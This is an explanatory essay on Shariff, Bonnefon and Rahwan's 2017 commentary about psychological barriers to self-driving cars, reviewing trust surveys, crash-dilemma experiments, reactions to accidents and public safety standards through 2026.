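# Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan on the psychological roadblocks to self-driving cars

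## The 2017 article and the distrust it set out to explain

*Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (2017) is a three-page commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour* by the psychologists Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan. They argue that public distrust, more than engineering problems, may hold back self-driving cars that could save many lives, and that psychology can explain this distrust and suggest ways to reduce it.

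In 2017 Shariff worked at the University of California, Irvine, Bonnefon at the Toulouse School of Economics and Rahwan at the MIT Media Lab. Shariff later moved to the University of British Columbia and Rahwan to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. A year before the commentary, the three had published experiments on which self-driving cars people approve of and which they would buy. They also ran the Moral Machine, a website that collects public judgments on crash dilemmas. The commentary opens by citing an opinion poll and reports no new data except a running count of the Moral Machine's responses.

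### What counts as a self-driving car

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, drives itself without a human watching the road. The industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) gives working definitions. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must stay in control. Tesla's Autopilot, GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 driver assistance systems, even if their names suggest more. At Level 3, the car does all the driving until it prompts the human to take over. A Level 4 car needs no human attention under some conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers. American robotaxis operate only in parts of certain cities, according to Kelley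 Blue Book, which puts them at Level 4.

Shariff and colleagues write mostly about self-driving cars that consumers would buy. Nobody could buy one in 2017, when the motoring association AAA (2017) told the public that the cars on sale went no higher than Level 2. According to the AAA Foundation, this was still true of self-driving cars in April 2026: nobody could buy one, although people can now ride in one. The only fatal crash the commentary mentions, in May 2016, involved Autopilot, which is a driver-assistance system.

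### The argument

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan start from the claim that widespread adoption of self-driving cars would make people safer, happier and more efficient. The safety claim was a common forecast, and they give no crash data for it. In a fact sheet from the same year, AAA cited expert estimates that connected and automated vehicles could prevent up to 80% of crashes, but said it was too soon to tell whether the cars are safe.

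Shariff and colleagues define trust as being comfortable with "making oneself vulnerable to another entity in the pursuit of some benefit". By this definition, someone may accept that the car drives better than a person and still not trust it, out of dislike for being in its power. Shariff and colleagues argue that trust matters more as machines become more complex and their users more vulnerable, and that it will determine how many consumers adopt the cars and how far everyone else tolerates them. That tolerance matters because most people who encounter a robotaxi are not riding in it.

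Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan argue that three psychological factors undermine trust in self-driving cars, and a table in their commentary pairs each factor with remedies. One factor is ethical, because a self-driving car may have to shift risk between its passengers and the people around it. People think it is right for the car to minimise total harm (a utilitarian car) but would rather buy one that gives extra weight to its own passengers (a self-protective car). Shariff and colleagues advise shifting the discussion from relative risk (how passengers fare compared with other road users) to absolute risk (how much safer passengers become because there are fewer accidents overall). They also suggest appealing to buyers' wish to display their virtue.

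Overreaction to accidents is another roadblock. Crashes involving a new kind of car attract heavy coverage, and people think a risk is larger when examples come easily to mind or stir strong emotion. They also lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes a comparable mistake. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan advise warning the public that accidents will happen, being open about how the algorithms improve, and telling people the actual level of risk. Politicians might also use "fear placebos", which are visible, inexpensive measures that calm the public without giving up the benefits of the cars.

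The remaining roadblock is opacity. Passengers cannot see how the car reaches its decisions, so they struggle to predict what it will do. For this problem, the table lists a task for researchers but no advice for manufacturers. The task is to find out what information people need to form a mental model of the car, a simplified picture of what it perceives and how it decides.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan conclude that human drivers go on killing people every day that self-driving cars are delayed, so behavioural scientists have a moral duty to help write a new social contract for the roads. The urgency depends entirely on their opening claim about safety. If the cars available on a given day are no safer than the drivers they would replace, a day's delay prevents at least as many deaths as it causes, and people who distrust the cars are only being cautious. One could reasonably reply that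 the cars improve by being on the road, so delay now causes deaths later, but Shariff and colleagues do not make that argument. They were optimistic in writing that manufacturers were "speeding past the remaining technical challenges".

Rahwan was a little more careful about the engineering in *"Psychological roadblocks" for self-driving cars*, an MIT News interview with Dizikes that appeared on the day of publication. He listed the technical challenge first, then the legal and psychological ones, and said that unless people are comfortable putting their lives in the hands of AI, "none of this will matter". He said ordinary trust in products may not carry over because consumers are used to passive tools, whereas these cars act on their own and may learn behaviour that nobody programmed, and people have no mental model for that. He compared overestimates of the risk with the fear of flying.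 Dizikes asked whether the line about presenting the cars as "being perfected, not as perfect" was his advice to the industry. Rahwan said yes, because a company that overpromises gets into trouble. He added that even a small reduction in risk for both passengers and pedestrians would be progress worth taking seriously.

### The 78% and what happened to it

The commentary opens with a poll in which 78% of Americans said they were afraid to ride in an autonomous vehicle and 19% said they would trust one. AAA surveyed 1,012 adults by telephone for the poll in January 2017. Other reports of the survey round the share who were afraid to three-quarters. AAA's fact sheet also says "three-quarters", but it lists 19% as trusting and 4% as unsure, which leaves 77% or 78% afraid. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) took the 78% figure from AAA's statement,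 which also said the figure had not changed in a year.

In the same survey, 59% of respondents nevertheless wanted "autonomous technology" in their next car, by which AAA meant features such as automatic braking and lane keeping. But 54% said they would feel less safe driving an ordinary car among self-driving ones, and only 10% would feel safer. AAA thought experience would ease the fear. Drivers whose cars had assistance features were on average 75% more likely to trust those features than drivers without them. Unfamiliarity itself is not one of the commentary's roadblocks, though it overlaps with the missing mental model.

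AAA has repeated the question since, and the share of respondents who are afraid has risen and fallen. Fortune (2018) reported 63% in December 2017 and 73% the following April, weeks after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Teslarati (2024) reported 54% for 2021, 55% for 2022, 68% for 2023 and 66% for 2024. In 2025, 61% were afraid, 13% trusted the cars and 26% were unsure, according to My Central Oregon's *AAA: Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars*.

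Between 2017 and 2025, fear fell by 17 percentage points and trust fell by 6. Both could fall because the share of respondents who were unsure rose from 4% to 26%. Some of that rise may be due to a change in method, since AAA used telephone interviews in 2017 and a survey panel in 2025. Trust rose from 9% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, but with 888 respondents, sampling error alone could produce a change of about that size.

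The AAA Foundation ran a separate survey with different questions. Each year from 2019 to 2025, it questioned roughly 2,000 people, showed them a video explaining the levels of automation, and analysed the answers of licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of the video. Trust in Level 2 to prevent a crash rose over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Comfort with Level 5 fell for robotaxis, buses and privately owned cars but rose for subways and trains, so these drivers had not turned against automation in general.

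The foundation also had answers from the same 316 drivers at both ends of the period. Its figures add up to 107 who preferred Level 4 or 5 in 2019 or 2020, and 80 in 2024 or 2025. Of those who at first preferred Level 5, 57% later chose a lower level, but this is weak evidence of a wider shift because they could not have chosen a higher one. The group is small and not necessarily representative, but the overall decline matches the direction of the main survey.

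### The surveys of 2026

Five recent national surveys measure current opinion of self-driving cars. James reports Gallup's in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, Bishop (2026) reports the Pew Research Center's in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, and Batur and Pendyala report one by Arizona State University researchers in *America meets the self-driving car*. The other two are JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), a consumer study conducted with an MIT consortium, and YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026).

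| Survey | Sample | Attitude | Have ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| James (Gallup), October 2025 | US adults | 19% would own or lease a driverless car | 10% |
| Bishop (Pew), February 2026 | 5,119 adults | 7% extremely or very comfortable riding, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, February–March 2026 | 8,567 adults | 25% somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 7% |
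| JD Power, April 2026 | 2,898 vehicle owners | fewer than 25% comfortable riding | – |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 1,112 adult citizens | 32% would want to ride, 55% would not | 4% |

The survey results are more similar than they look. Pew's 7% leaves out people who would be "somewhat comfortable". Including them brings the total to 23%, close to Arizona State's 25% and JD Power's figure of just under 25%. YouGov's 32% is higher, probably because it asked whether people would want to ride if they had the opportunity, and some people will try something once even if it makes them uneasy. Fewer people say "afraid" in AAA's survey than say they would not be comfortable in Pew's, as one would expect, since "afraid" is the stronger word. It seems that about a quarter of American adults would ride in a self-driving car without much unease.

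The evidence on the trend is more mixed. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, reported in October that Americans might be warming to the cars. But Gallup found that the share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% in 2018 to 19% in 2025, while willingness to own one did not change. JD Power's confidence index was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026, even though the share of consumers who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026. Knowing the definition is much less than having a mental model in the commentary's sense, but the result gives reason to doubt that public education will raise confidence.

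The unease extends beyond the United States. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, report that 57% of adults across 29 countries were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car. Discomfort was above that average in the United States, while people in Japan and South Korea were more at ease.

People mostly say they distrust self-driving cars because they fear the cars will not work. In the AAA Foundation's 2025 survey, 81% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about malfunction at Level 5, compared with 47% at Level 2. YouGov's respondents named technical malfunction as a drawback of driverless taxis as often as the loss of drivers' jobs (59% each). Neither survey offered ethical dilemmas as an answer, so neither measures how much such dilemmas contribute to distrust. But doubt about whether the car can drive is a simpler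 explanation than any of the three roadblocks, and the commentary discusses it only briefly.

### Saying and riding

In late April 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offered rides in 11 American cities, including San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Gizmodo. Most Americans live where they can't easily take one, so the fact that they haven't ridden doesn't show whether they trust the cars. In YouGov's May survey, 59% said their town had no driverless taxis and 22% didn't know. Of the 19% who said their town had them, about one in six had taken a ride.

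The share of respondents who have ridden in a self-driving car ranges from 4% to 10% across the surveys. Growth in the service cannot explain the difference, because the highest figure, Gallup's 10%, is also the earliest. Some respondents may be counting trips in cars with driver assistance, in which case the lower figures are more accurate. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports AAA's finding that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without any supervision.

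People who have ridden in a self-driving car are far more comfortable with the technology. In the Arizona State survey, 72% of them would be comfortable riding alone, against 21% of everyone else, and in Pew's survey 40% were extremely or very comfortable, against 5%. Much of this gap must come from who chooses to ride, since riders tend to be younger, richer and more educated, and fearful people stay away. Comparing places avoids part of that problem. In a 2026 survey described by InsideEVs, 56% of women in Waymo's service areas worried more about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by human drivers, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. This difference is much smaller than the one between riders and non-riders, and people in the cities Waymo chose may already have been more receptive to the technology.

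Use can also grow while public opinion worsens. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of the company declined during the year even as more of them considered using it. A robotaxi service needs only a minority of people to like it, since a quarter of American adults is some 60 million possible customers, but the rest must tolerate it. In YouGov's May survey, 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own town, 31% were in favour, and 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars.

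## Ethical dilemmas: cars that people approve of but would not buy

A self-driving car divides risk between its passengers and other people even in ordinary driving. When it overtakes a cyclist with a lorry coming the other way, moving closer to the lorry makes the cyclist safer but puts the car's passengers in more danger. Shariff and colleagues thought most trade-offs would be small ones like this. Researchers have concentrated on the extreme case, in which the car cannot stop in time and must either hit several pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

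Human drivers sometimes face the same choice, but they react in a split second, so nobody can expect them to follow a principle they worked out beforehand. Shariff and colleagues think a manufacturer has a responsibility to deliberate because it has time to. But people approve of utilitarian cars and would rather buy self-protective ones, so the manufacturer risks public outrage if it sells self-protective cars and risks scaring customers away if it sells utilitarian ones.

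Mercedes-Benz ran into this problem in October 2016, as Muoio recounts in *This MIT professor says there is still one huge challenge with self-driving*. Christoph von Hugo, its driver-assistance manager, told a car magazine that future cars should "save the one in the car". Mercedes then complained that the quote was taken out of context. A spokesperson for Daimler, its parent company, said that the company had never decided in favour of a car's occupants and that neither programmers nor machines were entitled to weigh human lives.

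### The six surveys

The evidence that people want different cars as citizens and as customers comes from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Science* in 2016. Between June and November 2015 they ran six online surveys on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All respondents lived in the United States and earned 25 cents each. In the table, likelihood of buying and agreement with a law are on scales that run up to 100.

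| Sample | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | One passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 451 | One passenger or between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | A second person in the car, such as a family member | Median likelihood of buying: 19 for the utilitarian car, 50 for the self-protective car |
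| 267 | 100 points to divide among algorithms | The car that kills its passenger to save ten people had a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
| 376 | A law requiring the sacrifice | Average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 393 | Buying a car with and without such regulation | Median likelihood of buying: 21 with regulation, 59 without |

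Respondents in the first survey also rated how cars ought to work, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median answer was 85, though they expected real cars to be somewhat less utilitarian. When people imagined a family member beside them, they rated sacrificing the passengers as less moral, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint. Self-interest affected what they would buy much more than what they thought was right.

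Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone is safer if all cars minimise casualties, but each owner is safer still if theirs is the only car that doesn't.

The surveys are better evidence of the direction of the gap than of its size. Mechanical Turk workers do not necessarily represent Americans, and respondents were not spending real money. They also considered the purchase just after imagining their own death, whereas a car buyer would have little reason to think about such a rare event. Even the self-protective car scored only 50 out of 100 when a family member was aboard, so the responses may partly reflect reluctance to buy any self-driving car.

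### Why a utilitarian rule could cost lives

Governments often solve social dilemmas by making everyone cooperate, as when they require children to be vaccinated before starting school. A law could likewise require every self-driving car to be utilitarian. But respondents disliked the idea and were much less likely to consider buying a self-driving car under such a law. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore feared that regulation would delay the adoption of self-driving cars, and that more people would die during the delay than the utilitarian rule would save.

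Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and a complete switch to self-driving cars would halve them. A utilitarian rule might save only another 200 people a year, because few crashes involve a choice between passengers and pedestrians. If the rule puts buyers off and delays the switch by a year, 20,000 more people die, and the rule would take 100 years to save that many. On these numbers, a regulator who only wanted to minimise deaths would let companies sell self-protective cars.

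The argument holds only if the cars are much safer than human drivers and the reluctance in the surveys carries over to real purchases. Bonnefon and colleagues were cautious about the second condition, writing that the gap between 21 and 59 reflected opinion at the very beginning of a public issue and might not last.

There is some evidence that a law could itself change opinion. In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, the legal scholar Bert Huang (2019) presented people with a driverless car's dilemma and randomly varied what they read about the law. More of them thought the passenger's sacrifice was morally required if they had read that cars had to by law minimise casualties without favouring passengers. But most people in the 2015 surveys already approved of the sacrifice. The obstacle was that they would not buy the car, and a stronger sense of duty may not change that.

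### Absolute risk and virtue signalling

Shariff and colleagues thought regulators were unlikely to allow cars that would never harm their passengers, whatever the danger to others. Manufacturers would therefore have to deal with buyers' fear that the car might decide to harm them. For this reason, Shariff and colleagues advised talking about passengers' absolute risk of dying rather than their risk relative to other road users.

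Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person's lifetime risk of dying in a car is 1 in 600, and that self-driving cars halve it to 1 in 1,200 by halving the number of crashes. Suppose also that a utilitarian rule raises the passenger's risk by 2%, to about 1 in 1,176, because the car will occasionally swerve to save a larger group. Out of a million people, about 1,667 would die in human-driven cars, 833 in self-protective cars and 850 in utilitarian ones. Someone who thinks only about the sacrifice notices the 17 extra deaths but overlooks that utilitarian cars would still kill 817 fewer passengers than human-driven cars.

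This is a good reply to someone choosing between a utilitarian car and an ordinary one, but it is weaker when the choice is between two self-driving cars, because the self-protective one is still 2% safer for its passengers. The buyer also has to believe that crashes will halve, and malfunction is the concern drivers report most often. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan later doubted that safety was the best way to sell the cars.

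The other remedy is to let buyers signal their virtue. Shariff and colleagues cite research on "green" purchases which found that the wish to look good strongly motivates people to buy ethical products, but only if others can see that the products are ethical. Their example is the Toyota Prius, a hybrid car whose distinctive shape showed that its owner cared about the environment. They also cite research showing that green marketing can backfire among people who do not identify with the environmental movement. They expected self-driving cars to avoid that backlash because hardly anyone objects to safer roads, less congestion and easier parking, and they thought owners could present themselves as "safe, smart, and prosocial".

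The cited research concerns green products, so it is only indirect evidence about self-driving cars. Neighbours can recognise a Prius by its shape and may notice that a car drives itself, but they cannot see whether its crash algorithm would make it swerve to save them. A manufacturer would therefore need a badge or something similar to identify the utilitarian version. Self-driving cars have also proved more controversial than Shariff and colleagues expected. Many of YouGov's respondents saw the loss of drivers' jobs as a drawback of driverless taxis, and people with that concern may not see the owner of a self-driving car as prosocial.

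### Passenger or pedestrian

The 2015 surveys asked people to imagine being in the car. Martin, Kusev and colleagues, in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), objected that this leaves out the pedestrian's perspective, even though everyone who owns a car is also a pedestrian. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), then tested whether showing people both perspectives would make a difference.

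They ran three online experiments with 300 people in each. Some participants read that they were the only passenger in a car heading for ten pedestrians. Others read that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten. In two of the experiments, everyone then had to divide all of an imaginary £50,000 between a car that would swerve, killing the passenger, and a car that would stay on course, killing the pedestrians.

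In the first experiment, people who imagined only being the passenger allocated £10,040 more to the self-protective car. People who imagined both roles allocated £30,027 more to the utilitarian car, a split of roughly £40,000 to £10,000. In a repeat of the experiment, the differences were £5,973 and £28,360. When the person in the story was a stranger, participants favoured the utilitarian car even if the stranger could only be the passenger, so self-interest seems to explain the original preference for the self-protective car. In the third experiment, Martin and colleagues asked how willing people were to buy and to ride in each car, and again the preference reversed. They advise manufacturers to present both perspectives when they advertise the cars' safety features.

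The effect is large, but it probably would not carry over to real purchases. In the story, the car that might hit you is the same car you might be riding in. In real life, the car you buy is hardly ever the one that hits you, and you are safer on foot only if *other people* buy utilitarian cars. Someone who fully appreciates that they are sometimes a pedestrian can still gain by buying a self-protective car and hoping that everyone else does the opposite, so the social dilemma remains. The experiments better support the conclusion that people who think about both roles would accept one utilitarian rule for all cars.

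Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, came closer to testing that conclusion directly. Veil-of-ignorance reasoning, which comes from political philosophy, means deciding what would be best without knowing which of the affected people you will be. In seven experiments with 6,261 people, participants first reasoned this way about a dilemma and then answered an ordinary version of it. In the self-driving car case, they considered whether the law should require cars to swerve, which would give them a 1 in 10 chance of dying, or to stay on course, which would give them a 9 in 10 chance. Afterwards they were more likely to choose the utilitarian policy. This matters because opposition to regulation was half of the problem Bonnefon and colleagues had found.

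Martin and colleagues object that these odds make the utilitarian answer the selfish one. That is true of the preparatory question, but participants then answered an ordinary question that involved no such odds, and Huang and colleagues report that reasoning about probabilities does not explain the result. The objection also applies to Martin and colleagues' own experiments. They say their participants had an even chance of being passenger or pedestrian, but the story gave no odds, and a reader who pictured one passenger and ten pedestrians could easily have assumed ten-to-one odds of being a pedestrian.

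People seem to become less impartial once they know their role. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) gave 239 Italians a dilemma with one passenger and three pedestrians, first without assigning them roles and then with each participant as the passenger or a pedestrian. More than half chose the utilitarian option before they knew their role. Once they knew, 72.3% of the "pedestrians" chose it, compared with only 27.5% of the "passengers". But only 28% of the passengers chose to protect themselves outright, while 44% preferred a manoeuvre that spread the danger over everyone, an option the 2015 surveys had not offered. Participants overall also found utilitarian cars the most appealing to buy, contrary to the 2015 result, although half of them had just imagined themselves as pedestrians.

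Small changes in the question can produce very different answers. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans to choose between saving one passenger and saving one pedestrian. Of those who imagined being the passenger, 32.4% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 22.8% of those who imagined being the pedestrian. Most of the imaginary passengers therefore chose to sacrifice themselves for one stranger, whereas only 23% of respondents in the 2015 surveys approved of sacrificing one passenger to save one pedestrian. None of these percentages is a reliable forecast of what people will do.

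A Chinese survey, *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (2023), seems at first to contradict the claim that buyers want self-protective cars. Sui asked 460 people about a car whose brakes fail in front of five pedestrians. Of these, 44% would buy a utilitarian car and 42% an "egoist" one that sacrifices pedestrians to protect its owner, which is not a statistically significant difference. Sui concludes that companies selling egoist cars would face rejection by customers as well as moral criticism.

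However, 77% would buy a "hybrid" car, which protects its owner whenever the owner is in danger and saves the larger group when only pedestrians are at risk. In every conflict between owner and pedestrians, the hybrid does the same thing as the egoist car. Its popularity suggests that buyers want protection but dislike a car designed without concern for anyone else. This leaves the dilemma of Bonnefon and colleagues largely intact, and manufacturers may be able to use the hybrid design to sell self-protective cars that customers would find more respectable.

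### Are the dilemmas realistic?

All these experiments derive from the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. The best-known experiment derived from it is the Moral Machine, a website that Rahwan and his collaborators launched in August 2016. According to Paulo and colleagues, visitors saw 13 pairs of crash outcomes and chose who should die in each, and the researchers worked out how much weight people gave to factors such as the number of lives saved, age and whether pedestrians were obeying the law. By the time of the commentary, the site had collected over 30 million decisions from more than 3 million people. Visitors judged what the car should do, not whether they would buy it, so their answers bear only on the approval side of the social dilemma.

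Many people think such scenarios are too artificial to be useful. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that trolley cases are a poor model for programming crashes. In a trolley case, one person decides on the spot, knows for certain what will happen and can ignore questions of legal responsibility. The people who design a car decide in advance, as a group, under uncertainty, and may be liable for the result. Eleven of Sui's respondents made the more practical objection that designers should avoid the dilemma by making the cars slower or more reliable.

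Rahwan conceded to Muoio that the scenarios look "very unrealistic" but said they were deliberately simple so that researchers could study how people think. He said the real question concerns "the overall principle that an algorithm has to use to decide relative risk". He thought no engineer would program a car to value one child at one and a half adults, but that if crash data showed a company's cars hit cyclists disproportionately often, its programmers should find out why. He therefore wanted companies to share their data with independent researchers.

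Another possible objection is that nobody programs the choice, because the car learns how to behave from data. The 2020 chapter *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* accepts that this complicates matters, but argues that the moral question stays the same and that the values that should guide direct programming should also, as far as possible, guide the training. In 2016, America's road safety regulator had similarly warned that software could contain an implicit ethical rule even if nobody had intended one.

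Rahwan's reply defends the ethical question well, because a car overtaking a cyclist has to leave some amount of room, and over millions of journeys that choice will affect who gets hurt. The reply gives much weaker support to the claim that the dilemma will put buyers off. The surveys found that people were reluctant to buy a car that would certainly kill its passenger in a given situation, and a slightly different position in the lane is unlikely to frighten anyone in the same way. According to *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, experimenters had mostly ignored the risk of injury, as opposed to certain death. Bonnefon and colleagues expected the rare cases to matter to the public because they are emotionally striking and would attract publicity. If so, much of the deterrent effect may depend on how often people hear about the dilemma, and surveys and websites about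 it add to the publicity.

### Hiring the car instead of buying it

The social dilemma described in 2016 is about customers choosing a car to own. So far no customer has faced that choice, because self-driving cars are available only as robotaxis. The company that runs them chooses the algorithm, and passengers can't pick a more protective one.

People still want a car to protect them when they hire it rather than own it. Shariff told Motherboard in 2016 that people did not want to be "putting themselves in a car that could decide to sacrifice them", which applies equally to taxis and private cars. In the third of Martin and colleagues' experiments, people who imagined themselves only as the passenger preferred the self-protective car by 1.27 points on a ten-point scale when asked about riding and by 1.09 when asked about buying. The questions did not mention taxis, but the results suggest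 that the preference for self-protection does not come from owning the car.

A passenger has much less reason to act on that preference, though. With the invented figures used earlier and a lifetime of 40,000 trips, the utilitarian rule adds about 1 in 2.4 billion to the risk of each ride. Few people would study a company's crash policy over so small a risk, and most would care more about the price and the wait. Lost sales would become a serious threat only if a rival advertised that it put its passengers first.

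A robotaxi company faces at least as great a threat of public outrage as a carmaker does. It operates the whole fleet under its own name, so it cannot say that the customer chose the algorithm, and it needs to be tolerated in cities where most people are not its passengers. The balance of pressures Shariff and colleagues described therefore shifts towards protecting people outside the car. If companies start selling self-driving cars to private owners, the original dilemma could return.

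## Overreaction to accidents: fear, algorithm aversion and demands for safety

Shariff and colleagues expected the public to overreact to ordinary crashes of self-driving cars, which are more common than crashes that force a car to choose its victim. Their example was the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016. Every major news organisation covered it, which was true of none of the other 40,200 road deaths in the United States that year. They predicted even more coverage the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian or a child, or two self-driving cars collided.

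Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan attribute the fear that follows heavy coverage of accidents to the availability heuristic (judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind) and the affect heuristic (judging it by how strong an emotion it provokes). People using either shortcut don't consider how many miles the cars drive without crashing.

Algorithm aversion could make the reaction worse. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave its best-known demonstration in 2015, using forecasting tasks rather than driving. Participants could earn money by relying on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example of students' performance. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the people. If passengers judge cars the same way, they will forgive a taxi driver for a mistake that would put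 them off robotaxis.

Shariff and colleagues thought such reactions could slow adoption in three ways. Customers might stay away, politicians might enact "suffocating restrictions", and juries might award damages so large that companies could not afford to run the cars.

### Honesty and fear placebos

Shariff and colleagues wanted companies to say openly that self-driving cars will crash and are still being perfected, while pointing out that they are safer than human drivers. They also wanted politicians to resist public pressure over unlikely risks, and suggested that those who feel they must act could offer a "fear placebo", a visible gesture meant to calm the public.

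The idea of a fear placebo comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who wrote in 2011 about overreaction to frightening but improbable risks. They argue that frightened people tend to neglect probability, so they may demand much the same protection against a tiny risk as against a considerable one. In their view, governments should try education first. If people are still afraid, officials should look for a cheap, highly visible measure that seems effective, because fear is unpleasant in itself and leads to bad decisions. For example, soldiers standing in an airport after a hijacking would be a fear placebo if they calmed travellers but stopped few attacks.

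Shariff and colleagues give no example for cars. A large button that makes the car pull over might work, since it would cost little and keep the car's benefits, but a rule requiring a human at the wheel would not work because it would remove most of the convenience.

A fear placebo is appropriate only when people are more afraid than they should be. If a car has a real fault, calming the public takes away pressure to fix it. Such a placebo is also hard to reconcile with the advice to be honest, since people who discover that a safety measure was mostly for show may trust the next one less.

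### The deaths of 2018

The first killing of a pedestrian by a self-driving car came five months after the commentary. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. A computer was driving the car at 39 miles per hour, with a backup driver behind the wheel. Uber took its self-driving cars off the roads for about nine months, according to Popular Science's *What will it take for humans to trust self-driving cars?* Later in March, a Tesla driver died in California while using Autopilot.

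In late 2017, AAA found that 63% of Americans were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The share had risen to 73% by April 2018 and was still 71% a year after Herzberg's death, so the fear outlasted the headlines. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the crashes caused the rise, but a ten-point increase in a few months is hard to explain otherwise.

It is less clear whether this was an overreaction. American drivers cover roughly 85 million miles for every road death, and Uber's test cars had driven only a few million. One death is too few to estimate a rate, but it gave people no reason to think Uber's cars were safer than human drivers. The comparison with 40,200 other deaths doesn't account for the vastly greater distance that human drivers cover. It was less reasonable to hold the crash against other companies' cars, but the public had little information to tell the companies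 apart.

### How safe is safe enough?

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) measured how safe people require self-driving cars to be before they will ride in them. They ran three studies with 4,566 Americans in total and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

The first study used a nationally representative sample of 1,745 people. Half said how safe a self-driving Uber or Lyft would have to be before they would ride in it. The other half answered the same question about a human driver whose safety record the company had calculated. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, meaning it avoided 10% of the accidents average drivers have. Respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and people who gave higher answers demanded safer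 cars.

Shariff and colleagues took the 66% as a sign of the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average. But most drivers can have fewer accidents than the mean, because a few dangerous drivers raise it. Suppose 100 drivers have 100 crashes in a decade, a mean of one each. Ten reckless drivers have seven crashes each, and the other 90 share the remaining 30, an average of a third of a crash each. If everyone drove like the 90, there would be 33 crashes instead of 100, so each of the 90 could correctly say that 67% of crashes would disappear.

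The second study, with 896 people, avoided this problem by asking respondents what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, however uneven crash rates are. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, so many respondents must have been wrong. The scale also let people rate themselves below average, unlike the first study's.

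In the third study, 1,925 Mechanical Turk workers used the percentile scale. On average they required a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. Half of them had first read about the better-than-average effect. This lowered the average self-rating from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and also lowered the standard for human drivers, but it had no statistically significant effect on the standard for self-driving cars. People who rate their own driving highly do demand more of the cars, but lowering their self-ratings does not seem to reduce that demand.

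The percentile scale shows that people are overconfident, but not that they are wrong to reject a car only slightly safer than the mean. In the invented example, a car 10% safer than the mean would have 0.9 crashes per decade, nearly three times as many as a typical driver. The 90 careful drivers would be right to keep driving themselves, and the benefit would come from persuading the ten reckless ones to switch. But for someone choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi, the relevant comparison is with the taxi driver.

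The gap between 79 and 68 is better evidence of a double standard, since both figures describe being driven by someone or something else. The 2017 commentary described algorithm aversion as losing faith in an algorithm after it makes an error. This gap is not quite the same, because nobody in these studies saw a car make a mistake. Some of the gap may also be reasonable, since a fault in a company's software is present in every car that runs it, while a bad driver endangers the people nearby. Not everyone held the cars to a higher standard. In the second study, 19 people said they would ride in a self-driving car even if it ranked among the worst drivers, and only one said the same of a human.

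### The case for releasing the cars early

The studies matter because delaying self-driving cars could lead to more deaths. In a 2017 report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared allowing the cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to Shariff and colleagues' summary, the early start would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years. The cars would begin saving lives sooner, and driving on real roads would provide the data needed to make them safer.

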